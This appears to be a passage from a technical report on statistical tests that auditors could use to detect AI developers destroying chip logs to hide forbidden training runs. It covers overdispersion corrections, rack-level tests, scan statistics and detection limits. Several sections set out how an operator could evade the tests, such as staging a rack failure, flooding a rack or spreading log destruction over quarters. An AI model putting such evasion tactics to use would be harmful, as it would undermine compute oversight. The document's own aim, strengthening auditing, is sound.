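Before correcting the p-value, the auditor should check whether losses really are overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than independent failures would. Suppose a comparable fleet that nobody suspects lost 72 logs last quarter, spread over its 200 racks like this:

| Logs lost in the rack | Racks observed | Racks expected if losses are independent |
|---|---|---|
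| 0 | 146 | 139.5 |
| 1 | 46 | 50.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 4 or more | 1 (with ten) | 0.1 |

The usual test compares each rack's count *x<sub>i</sub>* with the mean *x̄*, which is 0.36:

*D* = Σ (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x̄*)² / *x̄*.

If losses are independent, *D* should be close to the number of racks minus one, or 199. Here it is 439, so the counts vary 2.2 times as much as expected. With so few losses per rack, a chi-square table may give a poor p-value for *D*. The auditor can instead simulate scattering 72 losses at random over the fleet many thousands of times and count how often *D* reaches 439, which would be practically never.

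For a fixed number of missing logs, *D* and the rack score that Ford and colleagues use always rank cases in the same order. This quarter, 56 pairs of missing logs share a rack, whereas random scattering would produce about 13 such pairs on average. The rack with ten missing logs accounts for 45 of the 56.

An operator who destroys the logs from two racks also creates a group of losses, so grouping is not evidence of innocence. The auditor should therefore measure overdispersion, as well as the baseline, in a fleet that nobody suspects.

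### Four ways to correct the test

The simplest method, quasi-Poisson, keeps the expected count of 72 but multiplies the variance by the dispersion factor *φ*, which is the design effect or an estimate of it, such as *D*/199. With *φ* at 4.55, the excess is 28/√(4.55 × 72), or 1.55 standard deviations, and the p-value is 0.06. The method requires no assumption about why the losses cluster. But it supplies only a variance, so the auditor has to calculate the p-value from a normal distribution, which understates the probability of very high counts.

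The negative binomial distribution, used earlier to describe uncertainty about the baseline, has a longer upper tail. Here it describes real differences between racks, assuming their loss rates follow a gamma distribution. The earlier formula still applies, with *φ* replacing 1 + *t*/*b* and the shape *a* equal to *E*/(*φ* − 1), where *E* is the expected count.

In the example, *a* is 20.3 and the chance of 100 or more is 0.07. The formula also works for chips with different exposures, and the auditor can account for uncertainty in the baseline by adding its variance. If the baseline has a relative error of 13%, as it would if the auditor had examined 220 dead chips, this adds 88 to the variance and raises the p-value to about 0.10.

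The choice between a Poisson and a negative binomial model can change a conclusion. El-Sayed and Schroeder fitted both to the number of outages per node in one cluster, using temperature, workload and position as possible explanations. A node's maximum temperature was significant in the Poisson model (p = 0.04) but not in the negative binomial model (p = 0.28). The two measures of workload were significant in both.

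The beta-binomial fits the structure of a rack most closely, because it respects the fact that a rack of 72 chips can't lose more than 72 logs. Each rack has its own loss probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and the chance that it loses *k* logs is

P(*k*) = C(*m*, *k*) × B(*k* + *α*, *m* − *k* + *β*) / B(*α*, *β*),

where B is the beta function, *α* = *b*(1/*r* − 1) and *β* = (1 − *b*)(1/*r* − 1). With a correlation of 0.05, about 86% of racks would lose nothing in a quarter, compared with 70% if chips were independent. The auditor simulates 200 such racks many times to get the distribution of the total, and the p-value is again 0.07. The extra work pays off when losses are common enough for the limit of 72 to matter.

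Resampling by rack avoids having to choose a distribution. A computer draws 200 racks at random from the unsuspected fleet, returning each one before the next draw, and adds up their missing logs. It repeats this thousands of times. Since each rack's losses stay together, the totals keep whatever grouping the real racks had. With the 200 racks in the table, about 2.5% of the totals would reach 100, close to the 2% that the negative binomial gives for the same data. If racks on one cooling loop fail together, the computer should draw whole loops instead, but an auditor may have only 20 loops to draw from.

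For most audits, the negative binomial is a reasonable default, with resampling as a check when there is enough clean data.

### Estimating the correlation

The auditor can turn a measured dispersion factor into a correlation by reversing the design effect:

*r* = (*φ* − 1) / (*m* − 1).

For the fleet in the table this is 1.2/71, or 0.017. Before estimating *r*, the auditor should remove differences that persist from quarter to quarter, such as the higher failure rate in Titan's top cages, because they belong in the expected count.

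Published failure studies rarely report a correlation, but it can sometimes be calculated from how often a second failure follows a first. If one chip in a rack has lost its log, the chance that another has too is *b* + *r*(1 − *b*). At the example's baseline *b* and a correlation *r* of 0.05, that chance is 5.5%, or 11 times the usual risk. The same formula gives a correlation of roughly 0.026 for weekly failures in the Los Alamos figures, and 0.009 for daily failures, where the chance rose from 0.31% to 1.2%. In a rack of 72 chips, these correlations would mean design effects of 2.9 and 1.6.

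The comparison is loose, because those were outages of whole nodes and El-Sayed and Schroeder looked at the period after a failure rather than the period in which it occurred. But the two results suggest that the correlation depends on the length of the period, so an auditor who reads logs quarterly should estimate it from quarterly counts. Nobody has measured this correlation for missing logs, so the 0.05 in the example is an assumption.

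An estimate from one quarter can also depend on a single rack. Without the rack that lost ten logs, the dispersion factor in the table falls from 2.2 to 1.05 and the correlation almost disappears. The p-value for 100 missing logs would then be close to 0.001 instead of 0.02.

### Why rare, large events defeat these models

Suppose 95% of losses are independent and the other 5% come from accidents that wipe out a whole rack. The example fleet would then average 68.4 isolated losses a quarter, plus one wiped-out rack every five years. The variance of the quarterly count would be 68.4 + 0.05 × 72², or 327.6, the same as a correlation of 0.05 produces. An auditor who knew only the variance would use the negative binomial and get a p-value of 0.07 for 100 missing logs.

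Yet this fleet would almost never lose 100 logs. In a quarter without a rack accident, the chance of losing 100 or more is 0.0002. In a quarter with one, the fleet would lose about 140, 72 of them from the same rack. A rack accident cannot explain 100 missing logs scattered over the fleet, but they will still pass a test that allows for rack accidents.

Past data may not help much with events this rare. Over two years, the chance of seeing no wiped-out rack is 67%, and the auditor would then estimate a correlation near zero. If one rack were wiped out, the estimate would be about 0.12. Neither estimate is close to 0.05. Resampling has the same weakness because it can't produce an accident missing from the data.

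Larger events are even harder to allow for. If an event like the one that night in November 2015 hit 32% of the example fleet, it would affect 4,608 chips. If a model had enough variance to make that number unremarkable, almost any amount of concealment would also pass the test.

### Counting events instead of chips

The alternative is to count each group of related losses once. Ford and colleagues modeled data loss this way, assuming that failure events were independent but that a single event could disable many machines. Ignoring the correlation between machine failures typically made stored data look at least 100 times safer than it was.

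An auditor can do the same by counting all losses in one rack on one day as a single event. In the fleet with rare rack accidents, the expected number of events is about 68.5 a quarter. Suppose the auditor finds 140 missing logs, 72 from one rack that failed on one afternoon and 68 lost on separate occasions. These count as 69 events, which is normal for a quarter if the rack failure was genuine. But 100 logs lost on separate occasions count as 100 events, which gives a p-value of 0.0002.

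Lu joined outages on consecutive days into one batch, which worked for an array of 12 large machines. With 14,400 chips and 0.8 losses a day, that rule would merge many unrelated failures. Grouping only losses in the same rack on the same day solves the problem, since a quarter's 72 independent losses would produce such a match by chance only about once in seven quarters. Faults that spread beyond a rack, such as a firmware bug, need a separate rule that groups losses by shared firmware version or power feed. The parties should agree on these rules before the reading, and the baseline must count events in the same way.

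The auditor also needs to know when each log was lost. If chips send records to the auditor's server, the time of the last message is a good estimate. Otherwise the time has to come from automatic monitoring. Repair dates are a poor substitute. Wang and colleagues found that operators took 42 days on average to respond to a failure, with a median of six days, and suggest that operators often deal with failures in batches. Repair records can therefore make unrelated failures look like a group.

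Events are not fully independent either. At Los Alamos, power problems raised failure rates for weeks afterwards, and Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of independence does not always hold. The auditor should still check the event counts for overdispersion, though the correction is likely to be much smaller than for chip counts.

### Could an operator stage a rack failure?

If the test counts events, an operator could put a forbidden run in one rack, destroy all 72 logs and blame a cooling failure, and the test would count only one event. A test that counts chips has a similar loophole if it assumes a high correlation between failures.

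For this reason, the auditor can't accept a claim of group failure on the operator's word alone. Each claimed event must match power, cooling and maintenance records that the operator can't alter. These might include the electricity supplier's meter readings, data from sealed sensors on the coolant supply and the manufacturer's receipts for returned parts. If no such record shows the event, the auditor should count all 72 logs as separate losses.

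A real accident usually affects more than the logs. At Los Alamos, about 25% of the nodes hit by a power cut or power spike needed unscheduled hardware maintenance within a month, nearly 90 times the normal rate. Power supplies, memory and circuit boards failed more often, while processors showed no clear increase. If 72 logs are missing because a rack supposedly lost power, but nothing else in the rack needed repair and equipment on the same feed ran normally, the auditor should doubt the explanation.

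The timing of the losses is another check. In Google's clusters, a power cut took down many machines in quick succession, while a software update took them down more gradually, at regular intervals. A rack whose chips stopped one by one over an hour probably did not lose its power supply.

An operator could deliberately cause a real failure, for example by cutting the power to the rack. The meter readings would then support the operator's claim, but a power cut should not erase durable storage. The auditor can compare the share of logs lost with the share lost in other confirmed power cuts, and examine the chips. Flooding the rack would be more effective, because it could destroy the storage and the cooling records would show a real leak. Independent records can confirm that a leak happened, but they may not show whether someone caused it.

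An honest operator may be unable to explain a real group failure. On one night in 2015, thousands of drives reported failures, and the monitoring system recorded the time of each report, but investigators found no cause. Repair records may also be missing at first, since a tenth of the tickets that Wang and colleagues studied waited more than 140 days for a response. The auditor should require operators to report a group failure as soon as monitoring detects it and to keep the damaged hardware for inspection, but should not require them to know the cause.

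## Testing whether losses fall on chips active in one period

An operator who wants to hide a training run has to lose the logs of the chips that took part in it. Hardware failure doesn't depend on what a log would have shown. The auditor should therefore check which chips lost their logs as well as how many did, because the losses may be concentrated on chips active in one period even when the total is normal.

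Suppose the auditor of the example fleet finds 72 missing logs, the expected number. An honest operator would lose that many or more about half the time, so the total is not suspicious. The auditor has also divided the quarter into 12 periods of seven or eight days, and power records show that 2,000 of the 14,400 chips were training models during the first period. Those chips account for 30 of the 72 missing logs, when about 10 would be expected.

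The total can look normal if the assumed rate of benign loss is too high. The other 12,400 chips lost 42 logs, or 0.34%. If that is the true rate of benign loss, the whole fleet should have lost about 49 logs, and the operator could destroy 23 more before the total reached 72. For example, a forbidden run on a few dozen of the 2,000 chips might have left 20 incriminating logs, all of which the operator destroyed. The other ten losses among the 2,000 would then be benign, and the 1,970 surviving logs would show only permitted training.

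### Finding out which chips were active

A missing log can't show what its chip was doing, so the auditor needs another record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists data that computing providers already collect for commercial reasons, including chip-hours, the types of chip allocated, power draw and network use. Job-scheduling software also records which chips ran each job. These records can be very precise, but the operator keeps them and could alter them.

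Devices outside the operator's control are safer. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and sensors that would measure power use. Taps could be especially useful here because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. Power measurements would be most accurate with a sensor on every chip, but one per rack would be cheaper.

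Training can also be recognised from power use, because the chips compute together and then exchange results, which makes their power draw rise and fall about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre and looked for this cycle in the readings of a single outside meter. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected it in at least 96% of five-minute windows, with a false alarm rate of 1%. An operator who varied the amount of work in each cycle could hide up to 73% of the windows, but the method still detected 87% of those runs within a day.

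These results may not carry over to a small job in a large fleet. In the simulation, the main run accounted for 90% of the peak power of all the AI work behind the meter. A job on 28 of the example's 200 racks would be much fainter in the whole building's meter readings, so the auditor would probably need meters on the racks. The method also detects any regular cycle, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that some permitted work, such as running a finished model on large batches of data, could produce one. Measurements closer to the chip can better separate training from permitted work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current flowing into a single GPU, and its data include training hidden inside work declared as answering users' requests.

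Random mistakes about which chips were active weaken the test without biasing it against the operator, and so do imprecise records. If the meters could show only that half the fleet was training, and the same 20 logs were destroyed, about 48 of the 72 losses would fall in that half, compared with an expected 36. The p-value would be about 0.003, compared with less than one in a million when the records narrow the group to 2,000 chips.

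Misclassifying chips is more dangerous when the mistakes depend on whether a log is missing. If the auditor classified most chips from the surviving logs and the rest from the scheduler's records, the two groups could differ for reasons unrelated to concealment. The auditor should classify every chip from the same outside records before learning which logs are missing.

### The two-by-two table

The auditor can now sort the fleet into four groups:

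| | Log missing | Log read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in the period | 30 | 1,970 | 2,000 |
| Not active | 42 | 12,358 | 12,400 |
| Total | 72 | 14,328 | 14,400 |

Fisher's exact test holds the totals fixed and gives the probability that chance alone would put at least 30 of the missing logs in the top row. If every chip was equally likely to lose its log, the 2,000 active chips are in effect a random sample of the fleet, and the earlier hypergeometric formula applies to them. Summing its probabilities for 30 to 72 missing logs gives a p-value of about seven in a billion.

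This calculation doesn't use the baseline rate, because the inactive chips provide the comparison. The test would give the same answer whether the auditor expected 30 missing logs in the quarter or 300, which is a major advantage given how uncertain the baseline is. But the test assumes that all the chips had the same chance of losing their logs and that they failed independently, and a real fleet is unlikely to satisfy either condition.

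### Comparing similar chips

Active and inactive chips may differ in age. Suppose new chips lose their logs three times as often as mature ones, and the operator used mostly new chips for the training. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test deals with this by making a separate table for each group of similar chips, known as a stratum. If stratum *i* has *N<sub>i</sub>* chips, of which *n<sub>i</sub>* were active and *m<sub>i</sub>* lost their logs, the expected number of missing logs among its active chips and the variance of that number are

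*E<sub>i</sub>* = *n<sub>i</sub>m<sub>i</sub>* / *N<sub>i</sub>* and *V<sub>i</sub>* = *n<sub>i</sub>m<sub>i</sub>*(*N<sub>i</sub>* − *n<sub>i</sub>*)(*N<sub>i</sub>* − *m<sub>i</sub>*) / [*N<sub>i</sub>*²(*N<sub>i</sub>* − 1)].

The auditor adds up the differences between observed and expected numbers and divides by the combined standard deviation:

*z* = Σ(*O<sub>i</sub>* − *E<sub>i</sub>*) / √Σ*V<sub>i</sub>*.

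Here is the calculation for a fleet in which 1,600 of the 2,000 active chips are new:

| Stratum | Chips | Active | Missing logs | Expected among active chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 3,600 | 1,600 | 36 | 16.0 |
| Mature | 10,800 | 400 | 36 | 1.3 |

The expected number rises from 10 to 17.3, and the 30 missing logs are 4.0 standard deviations above it. The exact p-value is about 0.0001. This is still strong evidence if chips fail independently, but it is more than 10,000 times weaker than the evidence from Fisher's test.

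The timing of losses can also distort the comparison. In the example, the training happened at the start of the quarter, when nearly all the chips were working. If it had started halfway through, a chip that failed in the first month could not have taken part. Its loss would be counted in the inactive group, making the active chips look more reliable than they are.

Suppose 36 of the 72 missing logs disappeared before training started and 36 afterwards, and that active chips lost 14 logs, all after training started. In a table for the whole quarter, the active chips have 14 missing logs, compared with an expected 10, and the p-value of 0.12 is unremarkable. But only the later 36 losses are relevant, and the active chips should have had about five of those, so the p-value falls to 0.0002.

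The log-rank test makes this correction automatically. *Review of statistical methods for survival analysis using genomic data* explains that the test builds a two-by-two table for each date when a unit fails, counting only the units still at risk on that date. The calculation is the same as for the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, with dates as the strata. The log-rank test's usual p-value comes from a normal approximation, which is unreliable for small counts. With 14 losses where five are expected, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.000008, about 25 times too low.

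### Keeping racks together

The 2,000 active chips fill about 28 racks, because an operator normally gives a large job whole racks. If one of those racks had an accident, all its losses would fall on the active side of the table, and Fisher's test would treat them as independent.

The negative binomial model of grouped failures gives a simple correction. With the total fixed at 72, the number of missing logs from active racks follows a beta-binomial distribution:

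P(*k*) = C(72, *k*) × B(*k* + *α*, 72 − *k* + *β*) / B(*α*, *β*),

where *α* = 10/(*φ* − 1), *β* = 62/(*φ* − 1) and *φ* is the design effect. At an intraclass correlation of 0.05, *φ* is 4.55 and the p-value rises from seven in a billion to 0.006. At a correlation of 0.02 it is 0.0003. The auditor can check these figures by simulating 200 racks many times and keeping only the simulations with exactly 72 losses.

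A permutation test does not require the auditor to assume a correlation. The auditor leaves each rack's losses where they are and has a computer pick 28 of the 200 racks at random, as if those had been the active ones. The computer repeats this many thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of picks in which the chosen racks have at least 30 missing logs in total.

The result depends heavily on how the losses are spread across racks. Suppose one active rack lost 20 logs and the other 52 losses were in 52 different racks, ten of them active. A random pick of racks reaches 30 losses only if it includes the rack with 20 and at least ten of the other 52. The first has a probability of 14% and the second, given the first, about 13%, so the p-value is 0.018. Now suppose the 30 losses were spread over 18 active racks, with no more than three in any of them, and the other 42 were spread just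 as thinly. The p-value is then far below one in a million, because rack accidents don't produce that pattern. The beta-binomial formula gives 0.006 in both cases, since it uses only the totals and the assumed correlation.

Permuting whole cooling loops instead of racks can leave few possible selections. If three of 20 loops were active, there are only 1,140 ways to choose three, so the p-value can't be below about 0.0009.

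### Searching for the period

The calculations so far assume that the auditor chose the first period before looking at the logs, perhaps because of a whistleblower's tip. If the auditor instead tested all 12 periods and reported the most suspicious, the p-value needs a correction for the search. Multiplying it by 12 gives a safe upper limit, which raises 0.006 to about 0.07.

The multiplication is often too strict, because the same racks may be busy in several periods, which makes the tests overlap. It is also awkward when the auditor doesn't know how long a run might have lasted, since allowing runs of one to four consecutive periods gives 42 overlapping possibilities.

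Epidemiologists use scan statistics for this problem. Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, searched New York's emergency department records for outbreaks of unknown place, size and duration. Their program looked at circles with a radius of up to five kilometres and periods of one to seven days. For each combination it compared the observed number of cases *c* with the expected number *μ*, out of a total of *C*, using the ratio

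(*c*/*μ*)<sup>*c*</sup> × ((*C* − *c*)/(*C* − *μ*))<sup>*C* − *c*</sup>.

For the chips, *c* is 30, *μ* is 10 and *C* is 72, so the ratio is about 16 million. This ratio means little by itself, because a search always reports the largest one it finds. The program therefore shuffled the dates of the cases among their locations, repeated the entire search and recorded the highest ratio each time. If the highest ratio from the real data ranks *R*th when included with those from *S* shuffled sets, the p-value is *R*/(*S* + 1). With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001.

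In a trial on a year of past data, the strongest signal based on patients' home addresses was 63 cases of diarrhoea over two days in the southern Bronx and northern Manhattan, where the program's expected count was 34.7. Chance would produce a signal that strong about once every five and a half years. A sharp citywide rise followed immediately.

An auditor would have to change the shuffling step to exchange the activity histories of whole racks, because moving individual losses around would break up the racks. After each shuffle, the computer should repeat the search over all the periods and record the strongest result. It should exchange histories only between racks of similar age. Kulldorff and colleagues similarly shuffled each day of the week separately, because some places are always busier on certain days.

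Their first attempts also produced several highly significant but false outbreaks because some hospitals had sent incomplete records. A broken power meter could similarly mislead an auditor by making an active rack look idle. Before running the search, the auditor should leave out racks and periods with incomplete power records, or fill the gaps from another source.

### Innocent reasons for a concentration

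Even a very low p-value shows only that active chips lost more logs than chance would explain. The most obvious innocent cause is heavy use. If busy chips lose their logs twice as often as idle ones, the expected number among the 2,000 active chips rises from 10 to 17.6. The evidence that load wears out chips is thin, but a factor of two would be enough to change the conclusion:

| Allowance made | Chips independent | Correlation 0.02 | Correlation 0.05 |
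|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000000007 | 0.0003 | 0.006 |
| Search of 12 periods | 0.00000008 | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| Busy chips lose logs twice as often | 0.0009 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The p-values in the rows that include a search are multiplied by 12, so they are upper limits. With a correlation of 0.05, either allowance alone raises the p-value above 5%, whereas Fisher's test gave seven in a billion. The auditor therefore needs evidence beyond the table of losses to distinguish between the possible causes.

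| Innocent cause | What the auditor should find if it is real | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in shared racks | Many losses in a few racks at nearly the same time, with matching power or cooling records | Losses spread over many racks and dates |
| A bad batch, delivered just before the job | High losses among chips from the same delivery that did other work | Normal losses among those chips |
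| Heavy load | More dead chips of every kind, and similar losses after other large jobs | An increase only in missing logs, after only one job |
| A faulty firmware update | High losses on all chips with that version, and a fault the manufacturer can reproduce | Losses only on updated chips that joined the job |

Counting dead chips with readable logs is a particularly useful way to check a claim that heavy load caused the losses. In the example's baseline, there are about two such chips for every missing log. The auditor should therefore find roughly 60 among the 2,000 chips if load caused all 30 losses, and about 20 if the operator destroyed 20 of the logs. The comparison could mislead if heavy use damages the log's memory more than the rest of the chip, but a laboratory could test for that on chips from another fleet.

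The other 11 periods can also help test whether load caused the losses. If the operator ran several large jobs during the quarter but only one group of chips lost many logs, load is a poor explanation unless that group's job was unusually demanding.

Some differences between active and inactive chips make concealment harder to detect, rather than creating a false sign of it. In a fleet managed like Titan, where the largest jobs went to the most reliable GPUs, the active chips should lose fewer logs than average. The true expected number would then be below 10, and the test would understate the excess.

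### Ships that stop transmitting

Fisheries researchers have tried to separate deliberate gaps from technical ones in a much larger set of records. Many fishing vessels carry a transponder that broadcasts their position to prevent collisions. When the signal disappears, the crew may have switched off the transponder, or satellites may have failed to pick up the signal. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) looked for deliberate gaps in data from 2017 to 2019.

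They started by removing gaps that poor reception could easily explain. They mapped how many messages satellites usually received in each part of the ocean and kept only gaps in areas with more than ten positions per vessel per day. They also dropped gaps within 50 nautical miles of shore, where crowded waters cause interference, and gaps shorter than 12 hours, which could occur when few satellites were overhead.

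Welch and colleagues next looked at how each vessel had been transmitting just before it went silent, because a strong signal that stops suddenly is more suspicious than one that was already patchy. They tried several versions of a rule based on this, using gaps already labelled as deliberate or not, and chose one that required at least 14 positions in the 12 hours before the gap. In the test set, the rule wrongly flagged 3.72% of the gaps that were not deliberate, and 86% of the gaps it flagged were deliberate. They chose it using a score that gives more weight to avoiding false accusations than to catching every case, and their figures imply that it found only about half of the deliberate gaps. The rule identified 55,368 suspected cases in the full data.

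An auditor could copy much of this. A chip that reported normal temperatures and no errors until its log vanished is like a ship with a strong signal, and one with weeks of memory errors is like a ship with patchy reception. The auditor lacks a labelled set of losses, but engineers could make one by deliberately destroying logs on test chips in various ways and comparing the results with ordinary failures.

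The 86% would not hold in a fleet where deliberate losses are rare. If 8 of 80 missing logs were deliberate, a rule with the same error rates would flag about four of those and about three of the 72 benign ones, so nearly half of the logs it flagged would be benign.

The study also compared where vessels stopped transmitting with where they fished, as an auditor would compare missing logs with chip activity. Suspected disabling was twice as likely as fishing to occur in or next to waters claimed by two countries, so the amount of fishing there could not explain how often disabling occurred. One vessel, the Oyang 77, switched off its transponder nine times near the edge of Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it fishing illegally inside them.

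But many crews seem to have had other motives. Tuna vessels often stopped transmitting in areas with high pirate activity. Off Alaska, where US authorities can track the fleet through a separate system, crews were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. Welch and colleagues could not confirm which gaps were illegal. An AI company might likewise destroy a log to protect a trade secret, which would break the logging rules but would not show that the company had done forbidden training.

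### Chips that fail after the auditor names them

If the auditor gives notice of an inspection, the date of the list creates a natural test. Suppose the auditor picks 60 chips at random and the operator has seven days to produce them. At the example's baseline of 2% a year, the expected number of logs lost in that week is

60 × 0.02 × 7/365 = 0.023.

The chance of losing at least one is 2.3%, so an honest operator would have a loss about once in 44 inspections. An auditor who inspects many operators will regularly see such losses. The chance of losing two or more is about 0.03%, or once in nearly 4,000 inspections.

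Grouped failures change this result very little, because a random sample contains few chips that share a rack. Even with a correlation of 0.05 over the week, the probability of two losses rises only to about 0.0004. If both lost chips come from the same rack, the auditor should still check whether that rack had an accident.

The auditor can compare the listed chips with the unlisted ones without relying on the baseline. About five of the 14,340 unlisted chips should lose their logs in the same week. If five unlisted chips and two of the 60 listed chips lose their logs, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.00035. If 100 unlisted chips lost their logs that week, the two listed losses would be much less surprising, and the auditor should look for a problem affecting the whole fleet.

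The comparison is fair only if the operator treats both groups alike. Shipping chips to a neutral site, as Shavit suggests, means shutting down their servers, removing the chips from the racks and transporting them. Any of these steps could break a chip that would have kept working if left running. The auditor should compare listed chips with chips that were shipped in a similar way in the past, or have the operator ship some extra chips whose logs the auditor has already copied. If those extra chips arrive intact and only chips with uncopied logs fail, rough handling is a weak explanation for the failures.

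The number of failures the operator needs to report depends on the size of the forbidden run. If the run used a tenth of the fleet, a sample of 60 chips would include about six of them, and the operator would have to lose all six logs within a week. The chance of six or more benign losses is about two in ten trillion. If the run used only 28 chips, the sample would have an 11% chance of including any of them, and would usually include just one if it did. The operator could then report a single failure, leaving the auditor with little evidence beyond a p-value of 2.3%.

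A shorter notice period makes that excuse less believable. With one day's notice, the chance of a benign loss falls to 0.3%. Better still, the auditor could have the listed chips send their hashes to a trusted server as soon as the list goes out, before the operator has time to interfere. If a chip then failed on the way to the inspection, no evidence would be lost, and if a chip didn't respond, the operator would have to explain why the same day.

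## How small a concealment the tests can detect

An auditor whose test finds nothing still needs to know how many logs the operator could have destroyed without triggering it. For the example fleet, that number is a few dozen. This might be enough to hide the training of a language model from 2020, but it is far too few to hide one of today's largest training runs.

### The detection limit

The detection limit is the smallest number of destroyed logs that a test flags with a chosen probability, usually 95%. At a 1% false alarm rate, the example's threshold is 93 missing logs if chips fail independently. Benign failures account for 72 on average, so an operator who destroyed 21 more would bring the average total to the threshold. The test would catch that operator only about half the time, because benign losses are as likely to fall below their average as above it. The detection limit is 35,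 because destroying 35 logs brings the total to at least 93 unless benign losses drop below 58, which happens in only about 4% of quarters.

If failures in a rack have a correlation of 0.05, the threshold rises to about 120. The average room is then 48 logs, and the detection limit is about 75 logs.

| Logs destroyed | Chance of a flag, independent failures | Chance of a flag, correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
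| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 11% | 3% |
| 21 | 51% | 8% |
| 28 | 81% | 14% |
| 35 | 95% | 23% |
| 48 | over 99% | 48% |
| 75 | over 99% | 95% |

The auditor can estimate the limit without a table by multiplying the standard deviation of the count by a fixed factor. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, gives a factor of 3.3 for a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection. The threshold must be 1.65 standard deviations above the average count without concealment to keep false alarms at 5%, and the average count with concealment must be another 1.65 above the threshold to give a 95% chance of detection. For the example fleet, with a standard deviation of 8.5, the estimated limit is 28 logs. At a 1% false alarm rate, the factor is about 4 and the estimated limit is 34 logs, one below the exact figure.

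### What kind of training run fits under the limit

Shavit lists how much computing several well-known models took, in H100-days (one H100 chip running for one day). Dividing by 91 gives the number of chips that could finish the same run in a quarter, which is also the number of logs the operator would have to lose. Chinchilla and PaLM are language models that Google's researchers described in 2022.

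| Run | H100-days | H100s for one quarter | Chance of a flag, independent failures | Chance of a flag, correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 40 | 99% | 32% |
| Chinchilla | 6,670 | 73 | over 99% | 93% |
| PaLM | 29,600 | 325 | over 99% | over 99% |

These figures assume that every chip works at its theoretical maximum, which no real training run achieves. At 40% of the maximum, Chinchilla would take 183 chips and be easy to detect. Faster chips make a run harder to detect. With chips three times as fast as an H100, which Shavit assumes in one projection, a Chinchilla-sized run at full efficiency would need only 24 chips, and the test would miss it about nine times in ten if failures were correlated.

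The operator may not have to lose a log for every chip. If the rules limit the total computing in a run, Shavit counts a snapshot as incriminating only if the chip made it after the run passed the limit. Suppose a run on 200 chips passes the limit five days before it ends. If each chip makes snapshots at random, once every ten days on average, 39% of the chips make one in those five days, so the operator needs to lose about 79 logs rather than 200.

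None of this would help an operator hide a frontier training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. At Shavit's rate for an H100, that is 5.8 million H100-days, or 64,000 chips for a quarter, more than four times the example fleet. Spreading the work over more time would not help much, because Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense. Even a nine-month run would take about 21,000 H100s, and an auditor would notice that many missing logs without a statistical test.

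The count test therefore matters most where the rules cover small runs, where the fleet is very large, or where the auditor reads only a sample.

### Larger fleets and smaller samples

Suppose the fleet has 144,000 chips instead of 14,400, with the same baseline and the same correlation within racks. The auditor now expects 720 missing logs. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the fleet's size, from 18 to 57, so the threshold is about 860, which leaves room to conceal 140 logs. That is a smaller share of the fleet (0.10%, down from 0.33%) but almost three times as many chips. The chance of flagging a Chinchilla-sized run falls from 93% to about 12%.

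A wrong baseline also matters more in a larger fleet. A 20% error amounts to 14 logs in the smaller fleet, well within the allowance for chance, but 144 logs in the larger one, which exceeds the allowance. If the true rate is 20% below the auditor's figure, the operator can destroy about 280 logs before the average count of missing logs reaches the threshold. If it is 20% above, the test will flag an honest operator about half the time.

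A relative error of 13% in the baseline raises the detection limit from 75 to about 85 for the small fleet, and from about 230 to about 440 for the large fleet.

According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre has the computing capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s, and this record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the site held 700,000 actual H100s, the auditor would expect 3,500 missing logs a quarter, and a 20% error in that baseline would be 700 logs. In a quarter, 700 chips could complete two PaLM-sized runs.

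When the auditor reads only a sample of chips, chance is the main limit on what the test can detect. In a random sample of 600 chips from the example fleet, the auditor expects three missing logs from hardware failure and needs at least nine to flag the fleet at the 1% level. The sample has a 95% chance of containing that many only if the operator has destroyed about 270 logs across the fleet. If the auditor reads every chip and failures are independent, 35 destroyed logs are enough for the same chance of detection.

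### Lowering the limit

Reading the logs more often helps most, because the operator must then lose more logs to hide the same work. A Chinchilla-sized run produces about 667 snapshots at one per chip every ten days. If the auditor reads the logs quarterly, all these snapshots are in 73 logs. If the auditor reads them weekly, each week's log is separate evidence, and about half of the chips add a new snapshot in any given week. The operator would then have to lose about 480 weekly logs over the quarter, while benign failures would still cause only 72 losses.

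The operator could get around this by reporting 73 chips dead in the first week and secretly continuing to use them. The auditor should therefore take custody of chips, or at least seal them, as soon as the operator reports them dead.

Sending copies to the auditor's server works even better, because the operator would have to interfere before each hash got through.

Keeping dead chips also lets a laboratory recover some of their logs. If it recovered half of the logs the auditor now counts as missing, the expected count would fall from 72 to 36. The detection limit would fall less, from 35 to 26, because chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the count. The laboratory might also recover a log that the operator had tried to destroy, which could expose the run.

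For large fleets, the auditor should put most effort into the baseline. Examining 220 dead chips instead of 30 cuts the baseline's relative error from 27% to 13%, which lowers the detection limit for the fleet of 144,000 from about 800 logs to about 440. For the example fleet, it makes more sense to handle grouped failures first, by checking claimed rack accidents against independent records and counting each confirmed accident once.

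### Adding up the quarters

An operator can also stay below the limit by destroying a few logs every quarter. Stretching a run out barely helps against random inspections, because the auditor has more chances to pick each chip. Shavit calculates that stretching raises the chance of escaping detection by less than five percentage points. It helps much more against a count of missing logs, since a small excess is hard to detect in any one quarter.

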